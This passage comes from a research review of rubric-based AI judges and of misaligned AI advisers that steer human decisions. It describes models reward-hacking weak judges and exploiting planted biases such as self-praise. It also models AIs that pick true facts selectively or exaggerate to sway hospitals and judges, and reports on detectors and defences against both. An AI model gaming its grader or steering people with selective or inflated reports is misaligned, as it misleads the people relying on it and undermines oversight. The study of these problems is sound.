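A language model sorted 53,447 cases in which the judge wrongly gave credit by cause. In 36% of them, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some. In 35%, the answer left out a required statement or its supporting reason, and the judge assumed the missing part or overlooked the omission. In the other 29%, the judge accepted a related idea, or just the right general topic, in place of the specific claim. The strong judge made about a seventh as many of these errors, but in nearly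 the same proportions.

Since a strong panel is too expensive for many projects, the team also looked for a warning sign that needs no second judge. They showed the model the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. When the model was trained with the weak judge, this likelihood stopped improving within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The weak judge's score kept rising almost to the last step, so a developer who watched only that score would have had no reason to stop training.

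The panel can also be wrong. When medical and science experts marked about 3,200 findings in each field, the strong training judge matched them about as well as the panel members did, so some of the 15% to 28% of new credit that the panel rejected may be correct. The weak judge matched the experts less well, which supports the contrast between the two runs, but the team trained only once in each setting.

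### Gaps in the rubric

Even with the strong judge's better findings, training did not improve the medical model's answers by every measure. A panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's on 85.8% of questions when using the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when judging without it.

Training raised the completeness of the answers from 4.56 to 5.63 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the answers nearly tripled in length. Factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00, relevance from 5.91 to 4.82, and conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80.

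Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to what the rubrics reward. About 90% of the weight was on criteria that are met when something is present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a clear style. Only 8.6% was on criteria that require the answer to be correct or to leave something out. It is easier to list what a good answer contains than every way an answer can go wrong. During training, the model went from meeting 27.6% of the first group to 42.5%, but slipped from 51.6% to 49.6% on the second. The evidence is a correlation, and the team did not retrain the model with a more balanced rubric to test the explanation.

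Training with the strong judge still reduced this problem. Without the rubric, the trained model's overall quality fell by 0.95 points in medicine, compared with 2.26 with the weak judge, and by 0.31 in science, compared with 1.65.

### Planting a known bias

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows exactly which biases the judge has or when the model begins to exploit them. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore planted known biases. One judge scored each answer against the rubric. A second judge looked only for a chosen feature and added a bonus of 0.5 when it found it. The model in training received the sum, while the researchers could see both parts.

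Researchers planted four biases in each of two training sets, HealthBench and the instruction-following set VerInstruct. The biases favored particular words, friendly phrases, self-praise and a fixed format. The small model Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs. It did not exploit friendly phrases on VerInstruct or the fixed format on HealthBench, perhaps because such answers were too rare there for the training to find them.

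An odds ratio above 1 in the table means the feature was more common in answers that did well on the rubric during the first 60 steps, and a ratio below 1 means it was less common in them.

| Training set | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Friendly phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
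| VerInstruct | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The model generally found a bias sooner when the favored feature tended to appear in good answers. Training then reinforced the feature along with the good answers before anyone could see that the feature itself was raising scores. This kind of bias is also the hardest to spot in a sample, because many of the answers that benefit from it deserve a high score anyway.

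The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench. Ordinary training raised its score to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bias lowered it to 36.1. Some of the affected models lost very little on Arena-Hard, a general test that also relies on an AI judge. Wang and colleagues suspect that the judge in that test rewards the same features.

The team also built a detector, an AI agent that reads the training logs. It could see the questions, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not how much of a score came from the bonus. It compared early answers with late ones, guessed what had changed, and searched the steps in between for where the change began. It found the exploitation in all six runs. Its estimate of when the exploitation began was within 16 steps of the researchers' own in five runs and 82 steps late in the sixth, where the fixed format spread gradually. Simpler monitors, which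 looked at three answers from each of 16 points in the training, missed the exploitation in all three HealthBench runs.

The detector was less reliable at identifying causes. In the run that rewarded closings such as "feel free", it reported that the answers were growing longer, though it cited the phrase as evidence. A developer who acted on that diagnosis might have penalised length and left the bias in place. All six runs contained a bias that the model had exploited, so the comparison does not measure how often the detector raises false alarms.

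### Hiding part of the rubric

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random part of the rubric at every training step to stop the model from relying on any one criterion. It keeps at least three criteria and scores the answers on those. All answers in a group are scored on the same criteria, so the comparison stays fair, and evaluation uses the full rubric. The method needs no extra calls to the judge.

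Suppose one answer leads its group only on one heavily weighted criterion, and another leads by a little on each of ten. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped at each step, the first answer loses its whole lead half the time, and the second loses all of it about once in a thousand steps. A trick that fools the judge on one criterion therefore earns an unreliable reward, while an answer that is better all round keeps most of its advantage. Averaged over many steps, the criteria keep the same relative weights. Yang and colleagues offer this explanation as an intuition, not a proven mechanism.

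They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o mini as the judge, then tested them on new questions with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without dropout, the largest model's medical score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score for the same answers rose to 72%. The table gives the stronger judge's average score late in training, between steps 400 and 600.

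| Model size and subject | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, medical | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion parameters, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion parameters, medical | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion parameters, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, medical | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

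Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the largest model lost 21.5 points between its peak and step 600 without dropout, and 16.4 points with half of the criteria dropped. The peaks were about equally high with and without dropout, so a developer who could afford the stronger judge and stopped training at the peak would have gained little from dropout. In medicine, the largest model scored slightly lower with 60% of the criteria dropped than with none dropped, probably because too little of the rubric remained.

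Most of the results come from a single training run, and the one setting that the team repeated gave inconsistent results. With the medium-sized model on medical questions, dropping half of the criteria gave a score of 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in another. The first run produced the largest medical gain in the table, and the second did no better than training without dropout. The largest model's science gains of 6 to 7 points are much larger than this 3.1-point difference, but most of the medical gains are not.

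Rubrics often state the same requirement several times, so dropout tends to leave at least one copy in place. If three criteria overlap and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. A variant called block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together. In Yang and colleagues' comparisons, it scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout. The largest gain was for the medium-sized model on medical questions, but there the better of the two ordinary runs beat both block runs.

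The team also tried changing the weights instead of dropping criteria, using a simplified version of an existing method, POW3R. It gives more weight to criteria on which the answers in a group receive different marks. The model trained this way scored 27.0 on the medical test, below the 28.2 from ordinary training, and the judge wrongly credited more criteria. The criteria that separate the answers may be the ones the model is learning to exploit, and giving them more weight would then speed up the exploitation. The original version of POW3R might do better.

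### A correct weight on a misread criterion

In training, a criterion's weight determines how much the model should give up on the other criteria to satisfy the judge on that one. Suppose a rubric gives accuracy 0.5, clarity 0.3 and brevity 0.2, and the judge marks an answer as accurate whenever it mentions the right topics. If the model can't answer a question correctly, it can admit this briefly and clearly, or write a long, clear reply that mentions every topic without getting the fact right.

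| | Correct score | Judge's score | Judge's score if accuracy counted 0.1, clarity 0.5 and brevity 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief admission | 50 | 50 | 90 |
| Long reply | 30 | 80 | 60 |

With correct findings, the brief admission wins by 20 points. With the judge's findings, the long reply wins by 30, and it would win whenever accuracy had a larger weight than brevity. Training on the judge's findings makes such replies more common. People who care more about accuracy than brevity have set their weights correctly, but the model learns to sound accurate because those weights are applied to the judge's incorrect findings.

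Adjusting the weights can help more when the rubric has gaps. If nearly all of the weight rewards content, people can add penalties for padding and false statements, which Mahmoud and colleagues name as a next step. But a penalty for false statements works only if the judge recognises them, and the judge in the example does not.

People who know that the judge misreads a criterion could also lower that criterion's weight until a better judge is available. In the example, cutting the weight on accuracy to 0.1 makes the brief admission win. The written weights would then reflect the judge's weaknesses as well as people's priorities, and anyone who read them later would conclude that accuracy hardly mattered.

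## How far can a supplier with its own aims steer the verdict?

An AI model trained on a weak judge's findings drifts towards whatever the judge overrates, even if nobody intends it. A supplier can also push the verdict on purpose, for instance if an AI company trains its model to favour a sponsor's products. Economists have studied this problem for decades, mostly with lobbyists, salespeople and expert advisers as the suppliers. In some of their models, the supplier can only choose which true facts to show the decision-maker, while in others it can also report false ones.

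### Persuading a judge with true evidence

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a judge who must convict or acquit a defendant. She considers both kinds of mistake equally bad, so she convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge and the prosecutor both know that 30% of defendants are guilty.

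The prosecutor chooses whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run and what to ask an expert witness. The law requires him to report the full result. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and what he wants. The table shows what happens to 100 defendants.

| Investigation | Convicted | Innocent people among them | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
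| Complete | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| The prosecutor's best choice | 60 | 30 | 70 |

The prosecutor's best investigation returns "guilty" for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A defendant with this result is as likely to be guilty as innocent, and the judge convicts. (The model assumes she convicts when the two verdicts are equally good. If the prosecutor doubted this, he could include 29 innocent people instead of 30.) She convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, although she knows only 30 are guilty.

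To see why he can't do better, let g be the share of guilty defendants who get the result "guilty", and h the share of innocent ones. The judge convicts on that result only if

0.3g ≥ 0.7h

She convicts a share of 0.3g + 0.7h of all defendants. Because 0.7h can't be larger than 0.3g, this share is at most 0.6g, which reaches 60% when g = 1.

The judge decides 70 of 100 cases correctly, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without any evidence. With the investigation, her 30 errors are wrongful convictions instead of wrongful acquittals.

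The prosecutor gains because the judge's verdict changes abruptly at 50%. She would acquit everyone anyway, so he loses nothing by convincing her that 40 of the defendants are certainly innocent. Half of the other 60 are guilty, which is enough for her to convict them all. If she instead set a fine in proportion to the probability of guilt, he would gain nothing, because her beliefs must still average 30% (0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0%). Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this average is the only limit that rational belief places on him.

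A device maker can use clinical trials in the same way. Suppose 30% of new devices work, and a hospital buys any device that has at least a 50% chance of working. The maker can design a trial that every working device passes, along with three in every seven useless ones. The hospital then buys 60% of the devices, although every trial report is accurate.

### The threshold still limits the supplier

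If the judge convicts only when the probability of guilt is at least t, the same steps give

largest share convicted = 0.3 ÷ t

| Judge's threshold | Largest share convicted | Innocent people convicted, per 100 defendants |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 30 |
| 60% | 50% | 20 |
| 75% | 40% | 10 |
| 90% | 33% | 3 |

The threshold therefore limits how far even a supplier that controls all the evidence can move the verdict. If the threshold were 30% or less, the judge would convict everyone without an investigation.

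A stricter threshold protects the innocent, but it doesn't always make the evidence more useful to the judge. She might require a 90% probability of guilt because she thinks convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. The prosecutor's best investigation then leads her to convict 30 guilty people and 3.3 innocent ones. The harm of the 3.3 wrong convictions, counted nine times, cancels the benefit of the 30 right ones, so by her own standards she is again no better off than if she had acquitted everyone.

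The judge gains if she commits to requiring stronger evidence than her own values call for. Suppose she considers convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one equally bad, but commits in advance to convicting only when the probability of guilt is at least 90%. The prosecutor then needs a much more accurate investigation to win a conviction, and the judge reaches the right verdict in about 97 cases out of 100 instead of 70. The commitment is hard to keep because she would rather convict when the evidence puts guilt at 80%. A hospital could make such a commitment with a written threshold that its staff can't waive.

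These limits hold only if the judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation. If she assumed that every investigation was complete, he could design one that found everyone guilty, and she would convict all 100.

### What people can learn from a misaligned AI

The judge learns nothing useful from the prosecutor, but she has only one question. In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) study a person who has several. The person guesses the answers to n yes-or-no questions and scores a point for each correct guess. An AI will see all the answers and wants the person to guess "yes" as often as possible. Before seeing them, it commits to a policy for what to report. The person knows this policy and the probability of each combination of answers.

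Without the AI's help, the person can expect a certain number of correct guesses, R₀, just from the odds. With an AI that uses the best policy for its own aim, the person can expect at most

(n + R₀) ÷ 2

The person therefore closes at most half of the gap between the unaided score and a perfect one. If there are ten facts and the odds alone give seven correct guesses, a misaligned AI can raise this to at most 8.5. An AI that aimed for correct guesses would reveal everything, and the person would get all ten right. Since the odds alone give at least half the guesses right, a misaligned AI cannot improve the person's score by more than a factor of 1.5.

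The proof starts by giving the person a point for each fact they guess correctly and the AI a point for each fact on which the person guesses "yes". If the true answer is "no", exactly one of them scores, and if it is "yes", both can. The expected combined score is therefore at most n, the number of facts, plus the expected number of true "yes" answers. Once the score reaches that limit, the AI can gain more only if the person scores less.

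Yachbes and Tardos describe a simple policy that gives the AI a good score. The AI names two possible cases, the real one and one drawn at random according to the odds, without revealing which is real. Every fact true in either case is now at least 50% likely, so the person guesses "yes" for all of them. The AI's best policy must score at least as well, so the person gets no more than the amount in the formula.

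If the facts are statistically independent, so that one gives no clue to another, the person gains nothing. The AI can treat each fact as the prosecutor treated the defendants. For a fact that is true 30% of the time, it gets a "yes" 60% of the time, and the person is right 70% of the time, as before. Rubric writers try to choose criteria that don't overlap, and if the facts behind those criteria are also statistically independent, a misaligned AI has the most room to steer the verdict.

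When the facts are connected, a report that makes one fact look likely may reveal another. In an example with six facts, the odds alone give the person 3.1 correct guesses. The AI would get 5.8 "yes" guesses if it could steer each fact separately, but the connections limit it to 5. The person gains the 0.8 guesses that the AI loses and gets 3.9 right, an improvement of 26%. For the worst-behaved cases, Yachbes and Tardos know only that the maximum gain lies between 26% and 50%. Weak connections help the person little. If no combination of facts is more than 5% less likely than it would be if the facts were independent, the gain on ten facts is at most half a correct guess.

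The AI in the model has complete information and no rivals, and it aims to get a "yes" on every fact. The person in the model draws perfect inferences from its reports, so they score at least as well as they would using the odds alone. Real people may take the reports at face value and do worse. The person also makes a separate guess on each fact, whereas a hospital combines its findings into one verdict, so the figure of 1.5 does not apply directly to a weighted score.

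### Choosing which true facts to show

People rarely have time to read everything about an option, so a supplier often chooses what they see. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) studies an algorithm that knows all the features of a case and shows the reader only a few, always with their true values. A "naive" reader uses the values and ignores that the algorithm selected them, while a "sophisticated" reader also asks why it chose those features.

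One of their examples has two features and room to show only one. In hospital terms, suppose a device has had either 0 or 1 recalls and either 0 or 9 reported injuries, with all four combinations equally likely. The algorithm shows the number of recalls if the two numbers have an odd sum, and the number of injuries otherwise. A sophisticated reader who sees "0 recalls" can work out that there were 9 injuries, because the sum has to be odd. A naive reader guesses 4.5 injuries, the average.

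The sophisticated reader is never wrong, while the naive reader's average squared error is 10.25. If the algorithm had always shown the injuries, the naive reader's error would have been 0.25. A selection rule that is perfect for one reader can therefore badly mislead another, even though every number is correct and the algorithm is meant to help both.

Guo and Spiess also tested their algorithms on 1,521 homes in the Minneapolis–St. Paul area. A simulated naive reader estimated each home's price and other characteristics from the features shown. The table compares the best simple way of showing the same features for every home with an algorithm that chose different features for each. An error of 1 is the reader's error when shown no features.

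| Features shown | Error, same features for every home | Error, features chosen for each home |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| All 43 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

This reader estimated home prices more accurately from ten well-chosen features than from all 43. The algorithm uses each home's actual price to choose the features, adding at each step the one that most improves the reader's estimates. Some of the features it leaves out would have made the estimates less accurate.

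The model assumes that the algorithm and the reader have the same aim. An algorithm designed to make a home look expensive could instead choose true features that raise the estimate. Guo and Spiess acknowledge that a designer with other aims could deceive in this way, mainly by leaving out the most relevant information. They still prefer highlighting to a written summary because the reader can check every value.

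Suppose a device's maker runs the hospital's AI, and the device has been tested in ten trials. The trials' benefit ratings vary around a correct value of 70 with a standard deviation of 10, and the AI reports only the three highest. Those three average about 81, because the top three of ten draws from a normal distribution lie on average 1.07 standard deviations above the mean. Benefit has a weight of 0.5, so the device's score rises by about 5.3 points. A device whose correct score is 66 now scores over 71 and passes.

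A hospital could subtract the 11 points if it knew that the AI always picked the best three of ten trials and how widely the trials' results vary. Even when the reader knows the selection rule, the correction can fail if the reader's model of the possible cases is inaccurate. On simulated homes that fitted the statistical model exactly, a sophisticated reader who saw three features had an error of 0.23, compared with 0.27 for a naive reader. On the real homes, which the model describes only roughly, the sophisticated reader did slightly worse than the naive one, with an error of 0.26 against 0.25.

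### When the supplier can exaggerate

In the cases so far, every reported fact was true. Economists call messages "cheap talk" when they cost nothing to send and the other side can't check them. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed that such messages can still carry information but become less precise as the two sides' aims diverge.

Suppose a supplier sees a device's correct safety rating, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and wants the hospital to believe a figure 12 points higher. If the hospital believed the supplier's numbers, the supplier would add 12 to each. If the hospital then subtracted 12, the supplier would add 24, and this would repeat with each further correction, so no exact number would stay credible.

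A supplier that wants the hospital to believe a rating 12 points too high may still report truthfully if its message is less precise. Suppose it reports only whether the rating, on a scale of 0 to 100, is below or above 26. The hospital then assumes the middle of the range, which is 13 for "below" and 63 for "above". If the correct rating is 20, the supplier would like the hospital to believe 32, which is closer to 13 than to 63, so it truthfully reports "below". If the rating is 30, it would like 42, which is closer to 63, so it truthfully reports "above". The boundary is 26 because at that rating the supplier would like 38, which is 25 points from both 13 and 63.

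The hospital gives up detail to get this honesty. It treats devices rated 27 and 99 as though both were rated 63. With a weight of 0.3 on safety, this can make the score wrong by up to 11 points in either direction.

In general, each range is longer than the one below it by four times the supplier's bias. If b is the bias as a fraction of the scale, the supplier can use N ranges only when

2bN(N − 1) < 1

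The supplier can credibly report which of two ranges a rating falls in only if its bias is below 0.25. If it wants the hospital to believe a rating 25 or more points too high, it can't credibly tell the hospital anything.

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) used this model to test how language models behave as suppliers. Each of eight language models saw the correct value, its own bias and the rule that determined its payoff, then sent one message. The receiver was a computer program that had learned how that language model's messages related to the correct values. The team collected 39,569 messages. The last two columns of the table show how much information about the correct value gets through, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it, to the nearest twentieth of the scale).

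| Supplier's bias, in points out of 100 | Most ranges possible in theory | Boundaries between the ranges | Information passed on, in theory | Information passed on by the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2, 9, 19, 33, 51, 74 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 4 | 1, 18, 51 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 3 | 1, 35 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 12 | 2 | 26 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models passed on far more than the theory predicts for a supplier that follows its own interest. They did not use ranges. They usually stated the correct value plus their bias, and at a bias of 1 point, 99.5% of the numbers were within 0.2 points of exactly that. Instructions to maximise their own payoff, rather than to be honest, made almost no difference. (The averages leave out Llama 3.3 70B, which broke the required format in 16.4% of its messages.)

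This exaggeration is harmless to a receiver who knows the bias, because subtracting it recovers the correct value. The program in the experiment could subtract it because it had seen many messages along with the correct values. If a hospital did not correct the numbers, every rating would be 12 points too high, and a device that deserves a score of 60 would pass with 72.

The models might also have behaved differently if vagueness had raised their payoffs. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues told them how many ranges the theory allows, the four models that reason at length before answering often stated the correct ranges. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 84% to 99% of its messages, while the other four models almost never did. But this lowered the models' own payoffs in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and bias, because the receiver had already learned to undo the exaggeration. The experiment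 therefore shows that some models can be strategically vague when prompted, but not whether they would be if it helped them.

Researchers disagree about whether persuasion or cheap talk describes AI better. Yachbes and Tardos assume that the AI settles on a policy beforehand, as the prosecutor does with his investigation. Hasani Balyani and colleagues argue that cheap talk fits better, because a language model answers after it has seen the case and can't commit to a policy that anyone else can verify. The better description probably depends on the buyer. A hospital that has tested a fixed version of a model on many cases with known answers has a good idea of its policy. If it has only a single report from a model it has never tested, it doesn't know the policy and can't tell how much to discount the report.

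### Inflated quality and lower weights

In many purchases, a supplier can exaggerate only so far before someone notices. *Competitive Procurement with Corruption* (Burguet and Che, 2004) models a buyer who scores bids on quality and price. An inspector judges the quality and can raise a firm's quality score, up to a limit, in return for a bribe.

The limit determines how many verdicts the inspector controls. Suppose he can add up to 10 points to any device's benefit rating, which has a weight of 0.5. This adds up to 5 points to the score, so he can get any device whose correct score is at least 65 past the threshold of 70. If the correct scores average 66 with a standard deviation of 5, then 21% of devices deserve to pass, but he can make 58% pass.

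Burguet and Che find that the buyer does best to give quality less weight than the buyer thinks it deserves. A lower weight makes the bribe less useful, because the inflated rating then adds less to the score. In the table's example, a hospital values quality and price equally, and the maker of device E has bribed the inspector to add 20 points to the device's quality rating.

| Device | Quality | Price rating | Score with quality at 0.5 | Score with quality at 0.4 |
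|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 60 | 70 | 65 | 66 |
| E, correct rating | 65 | 50 | 57.5 | 56 |
| E, inflated rating | 85 | 50 | 67.5 | 64 |
| F | 90 | 45 | 67.5 | 63 |

With equal weights, the hospital would buy E instead of D, although D is better by 7.5 points. If it lowers the weight on quality to 0.4, it buys D. But the lower weight also affects devices whose makers are honest. The hospital would prefer F to D by its own priorities, but with the new weights it buys D.

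The hospital wrote both sets of weights, and the inspector has no formal say in them. But quality counts for 0.4 instead of 0.5 because he could inflate the findings. A supplier can therefore influence the weights as well as the findings. The inspector has this influence even when he behaves honestly, because the hospital has to choose its weights before it knows whether he will.

### Do rival suppliers keep each other honest?

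A hospital could also ask several suppliers with different aims, hoping each would reveal what the others leave out. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) work out when this succeeds. In their model, a person consults several AIs before making a decision. Each AI has its own preferences about what the person does, and none needs to share the person's aims.

The condition is that some weighted average of the AIs' preferences, with no negative weights, matches the person's own preferences to within ε after adding a constant. One AI may overvalue one option and another AI a different option, provided the excesses cancel out in the average. The person doesn't need to know the weights.

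Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults several medical AIs, each sponsored by a drug company. Each AI prefers good treatments but also favours its sponsor's drugs. Suppose there are three companies with one drug each, and each AI values its sponsor's drug 0.3 too highly on a scale from 0 to 1. The average of the three AIs' values is then 0.1 too high for every drug, so the drug with the highest average is still the one the doctor would judge best.

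If the condition holds, competition gives the person nearly the same result as a single AI that fully shared the person's aims. The loss is at most 2ε in any equilibrium, a situation where no AI can do better for itself by changing only its own policy.

The proof asks what would happen if one AI switched to the policy that is best for the person:

- The person could follow that AI and ignore the others, and would get the best achievable result. The outcome would be the same whichever AI switched.
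- In an equilibrium, no AI gains by switching. Each AI must therefore like the current outcome at least as much as the one that is best for the person.
- The same must be true of any weighted average of the AIs' preferences. One such average nearly matches the person's preferences, so the person must also like the current outcome nearly as much as the best one.

The average can differ from the person's preferences by up to ε on the current outcome and by up to ε on the best one, so the person loses at most 2ε. If ε is 0.05, the loss is at most 0.10 on the scale from 0 to 1.

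The simplest version of the theorem also assumes that an AI sharing the person's aims could lead the person to the best action. A second version relaxes this assumption for people who report their beliefs honestly and are more likely to choose better actions but don't always do so. A third drops the assumption and has the person test all the AIs beforehand, then use only the best one, as a hospital might do before signing a contract.

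Collina and colleagues tested the condition on three datasets. In the first, GPT-4.1 mini stood in for the person and was told to judge 1,000 moral scenarios as an everyday person would. The rival AIs were the same model given 100 reworded versions of that instruction. The best weighted average of their answers had an error about 52% lower than the best single AI's. For film ratings, where real viewers' average ratings stood in for the person, the reduction was about 71%. A simple average worked poorly, and on the films it was worse than the best single AI. In the third test, weighted combinations of nine language models' answers to opinion polls matched individual Americans better than any one model did.

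These tests show that a suitable average often exists, but not that competing AIs would behave as the theorem predicts. To examine whether they would, the team simulated small markets with up to six AIs. Each AI started with the policy that suited it best, and the person chose the AI whose policy was most useful. The others then took turns offering policies that were better for themselves and for the person, until none could improve. The person's result never fell below the theoretical limit, though it sometimes equalled it, and in most cases adding a second AI brought a large gain.

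The theorem also assumes that the person draws perfect inferences from everything the AIs report and that the AIs reach an equilibrium. Collina and colleagues call their analysis highly stylised and point out that such equilibria are hard to compute even in simpler settings.

### When the rivals share a bias

Collina and colleagues explain why the condition might hold by supposing that every developer aims at the user's preferences and misses in a random direction. The misses are independent and have a mean of zero, so the average of many AIs comes close to those preferences. Their formula shows that 415 AIs are enough for a 95% chance of success with ten possible actions, ten possible states of the world and ε = 0.1. The experiments suggest that far fewer may be enough if the weights can be unequal. But no number is enough if all the AIs share a bias.

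The drug example has this kind of bias when the doctor can also prescribe nothing. The table shows how much each AI overvalues each option, and what happens when a fourth AI is added, from a health insurer that would rather not pay for any drug.

| Option | Company 1's AI | Company 2's AI | Company 3's AI | Average of the three | Insurer's AI | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.075 |
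| Drug 2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.075 |
| Drug 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.075 |
| No drug | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.075 |

The three companies compete over which drug the doctor prescribes, but they all gain when the doctor prescribes any drug. Their average overvalues every drug by 0.1 compared with no drug, so ε is 0.05 and the theorem allows a loss of up to 0.10. Suppose some patients would be better off by 0.05 without a drug, and the doctor spreads them evenly over the three drugs. Each AI loses 0.05 because its payoff includes the patients' welfare, but it gains 0.3 on the third of them who get its company's drug, or 0.1 on average. Each AI therefore has a net gain of 0.05 and no reason to tell the doctor that these patients would be better off without a drug.

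The insurer's AI is as biased as the others, but in the opposite direction. With all four AIs, the average is 0.075 too high for every option, so ε falls to zero. Adding a fourth drug company's AI instead would not have had this effect.

The makers' incentives also depend on which kind of verdict the hospital gives. If the hospital can buy only one device, the makers of A and B have opposite interests, and A's maker gains if its AI points out a safety problem with B. If the hospital approves every device that scores at least 70, the makers no longer compete for a place, and both gain if the hospital reads the evidence generously, for instance when it decides how to count a side effect that both devices cause.

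Competition between suppliers can only bring out facts that at least one of them knows. In the model, all the AIs see the same evidence and understand it correctly. But when AI judges all misread a criterion in the same way, as they often did in the tests of shared errors, none of them has the correct finding to reveal, even if their owners compete fiercely.

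## Do the people who set the weights notice wrong findings?

When every supplier misreads the same evidence, only the hospital's own staff are left to catch the mistake. In experiments, people sometimes follow AI-supplied information without realising it, and sometimes ignore it when it is right. The economic models in the previous section mostly assumed instead that people draw perfect conclusions from whatever an AI reports.

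### How far AI-supplied information moves people

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, asked 278 American adults to judge four products from Amazon, including a camera and a dog leash, as if buying them for a friend. Participants rated each product after reading the seller's description, again after reading either an AI summary of the customer reviews or four of the reviews, and a third time after reading whichever they had not yet read.

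The team reversed the judgments in Amazon's real AI summaries to get a positive and a negative version of each. For example, a camera's autofocus is fast in one version and slow in the other. Such a summary is mostly a set of findings on things like picture quality and battery life, and the reader decides how much each one matters.

On a five-point scale, the summary moved participants' opinion of the product 0.64 points in the direction of its slant, and their willingness to buy it 0.61 points. The effect depended heavily on what the summary contained and when people read it. The table gives the average shift in opinion for a person whose earlier rating was average, calculated from the coefficients of the team's statistical model.

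| | Summary read before the reviews | Summary read after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negative summary | 1.48 | 0.62 |
| Positive summary | 0.30 | 0.16 |

When participants read a negative summary first, their opinions moved by more than a third of the whole scale. Positive summaries may have had less room to raise opinions because participants had just read the seller's own description. About half of the ratings did not change after the summary, so the rest moved further than these averages suggest.

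Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, measured how people combine a number from an AI with their own. Their 69 participants, recruited through a university course, played city managers who had to forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a grant programme. They made a forecast, saw a recommended figure and then made a final forecast. The recommended figure was labelled as coming from the city's own AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert, but the researchers had in fact fixed all the figures in advance.

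The table shows how much of the final forecast came from the recommended figure. The second column comes from fitting one rule to all the forecasts together, which gives more influence to cases where the recommendation was far from the person's own forecast. The last column is the average, across people, of how far each person moved towards the recommendation.

| Label on the recommended figure | Share of the final forecast, all forecasts together | 95% confidence interval | Share, averaged over people |
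|---|---|---|---|
| City's AI system | 0.65 | 0.42–0.79 | 0.38 |
| Personal AI assistant | 0.55 | 0.36–0.70 | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.37–0.71 | 0.44 |

The two measures rank the sources in opposite orders, so the experiment doesn't show that people trust an AI more or less than a human expert. By either measure, people gave substantial weight to both the AI and the expert. When participants saw figures from both AIs, they gave 35% of the weight to their own forecast, 37% to the city's system, and 28% to the personal assistant.

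These shares determine how much of the AI's error remains in the final rating. Suppose a device deserves a score of 67 and needs 70 to pass. If the hospital enters the AI's ratings directly, the device wrongly passes when the AI overrates its benefit by more than 6 points. If a member of staff first rates the benefit correctly and then moves 65% of the way towards the AI's rating, the AI has to overrate it by more than 9.2 points. If they move 38% of the way, it has to overrate it by more than 15.8.

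A supplier can get round this protection if it knows how far people will move towards its advice. Liu and Sinchaisri's mathematical model describes an adviser who does this. Suppose the staff member's own rating is 70, the supplier wants the hospital to use 80, and people move 40% of the way towards advice. The supplier then reports 95, because 70 + 0.4 × 25 = 80.

### Judging before or after seeing the AI's assessment

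In many public offices, officials see the computer's assessment first and then confirm or change it. Prison officials in Catalonia work this way with RisCanvi, which rates how likely prisoners are to reoffend. They disagree with it 3.2% of the time, although only about two in ten of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. The agreement rate covers all prisoners, including those with low ratings, so it doesn't measure how often officials accept a wrong rating.

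*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this order of work matters. In the first experiment, 150 Spanish adults read witness statements about three criminal cases and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI's assessment agreed with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. Half of the participants gave their rating before they saw the AI's assessment, and the other half gave it afterwards. All of them also had to confirm or change the AI's assessment while it was on the screen.

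The table shows how many people reached the right answer in the third case, where the AI was wrong.

| | Own judgment | Answer when confirming or changing the AI's assessment |
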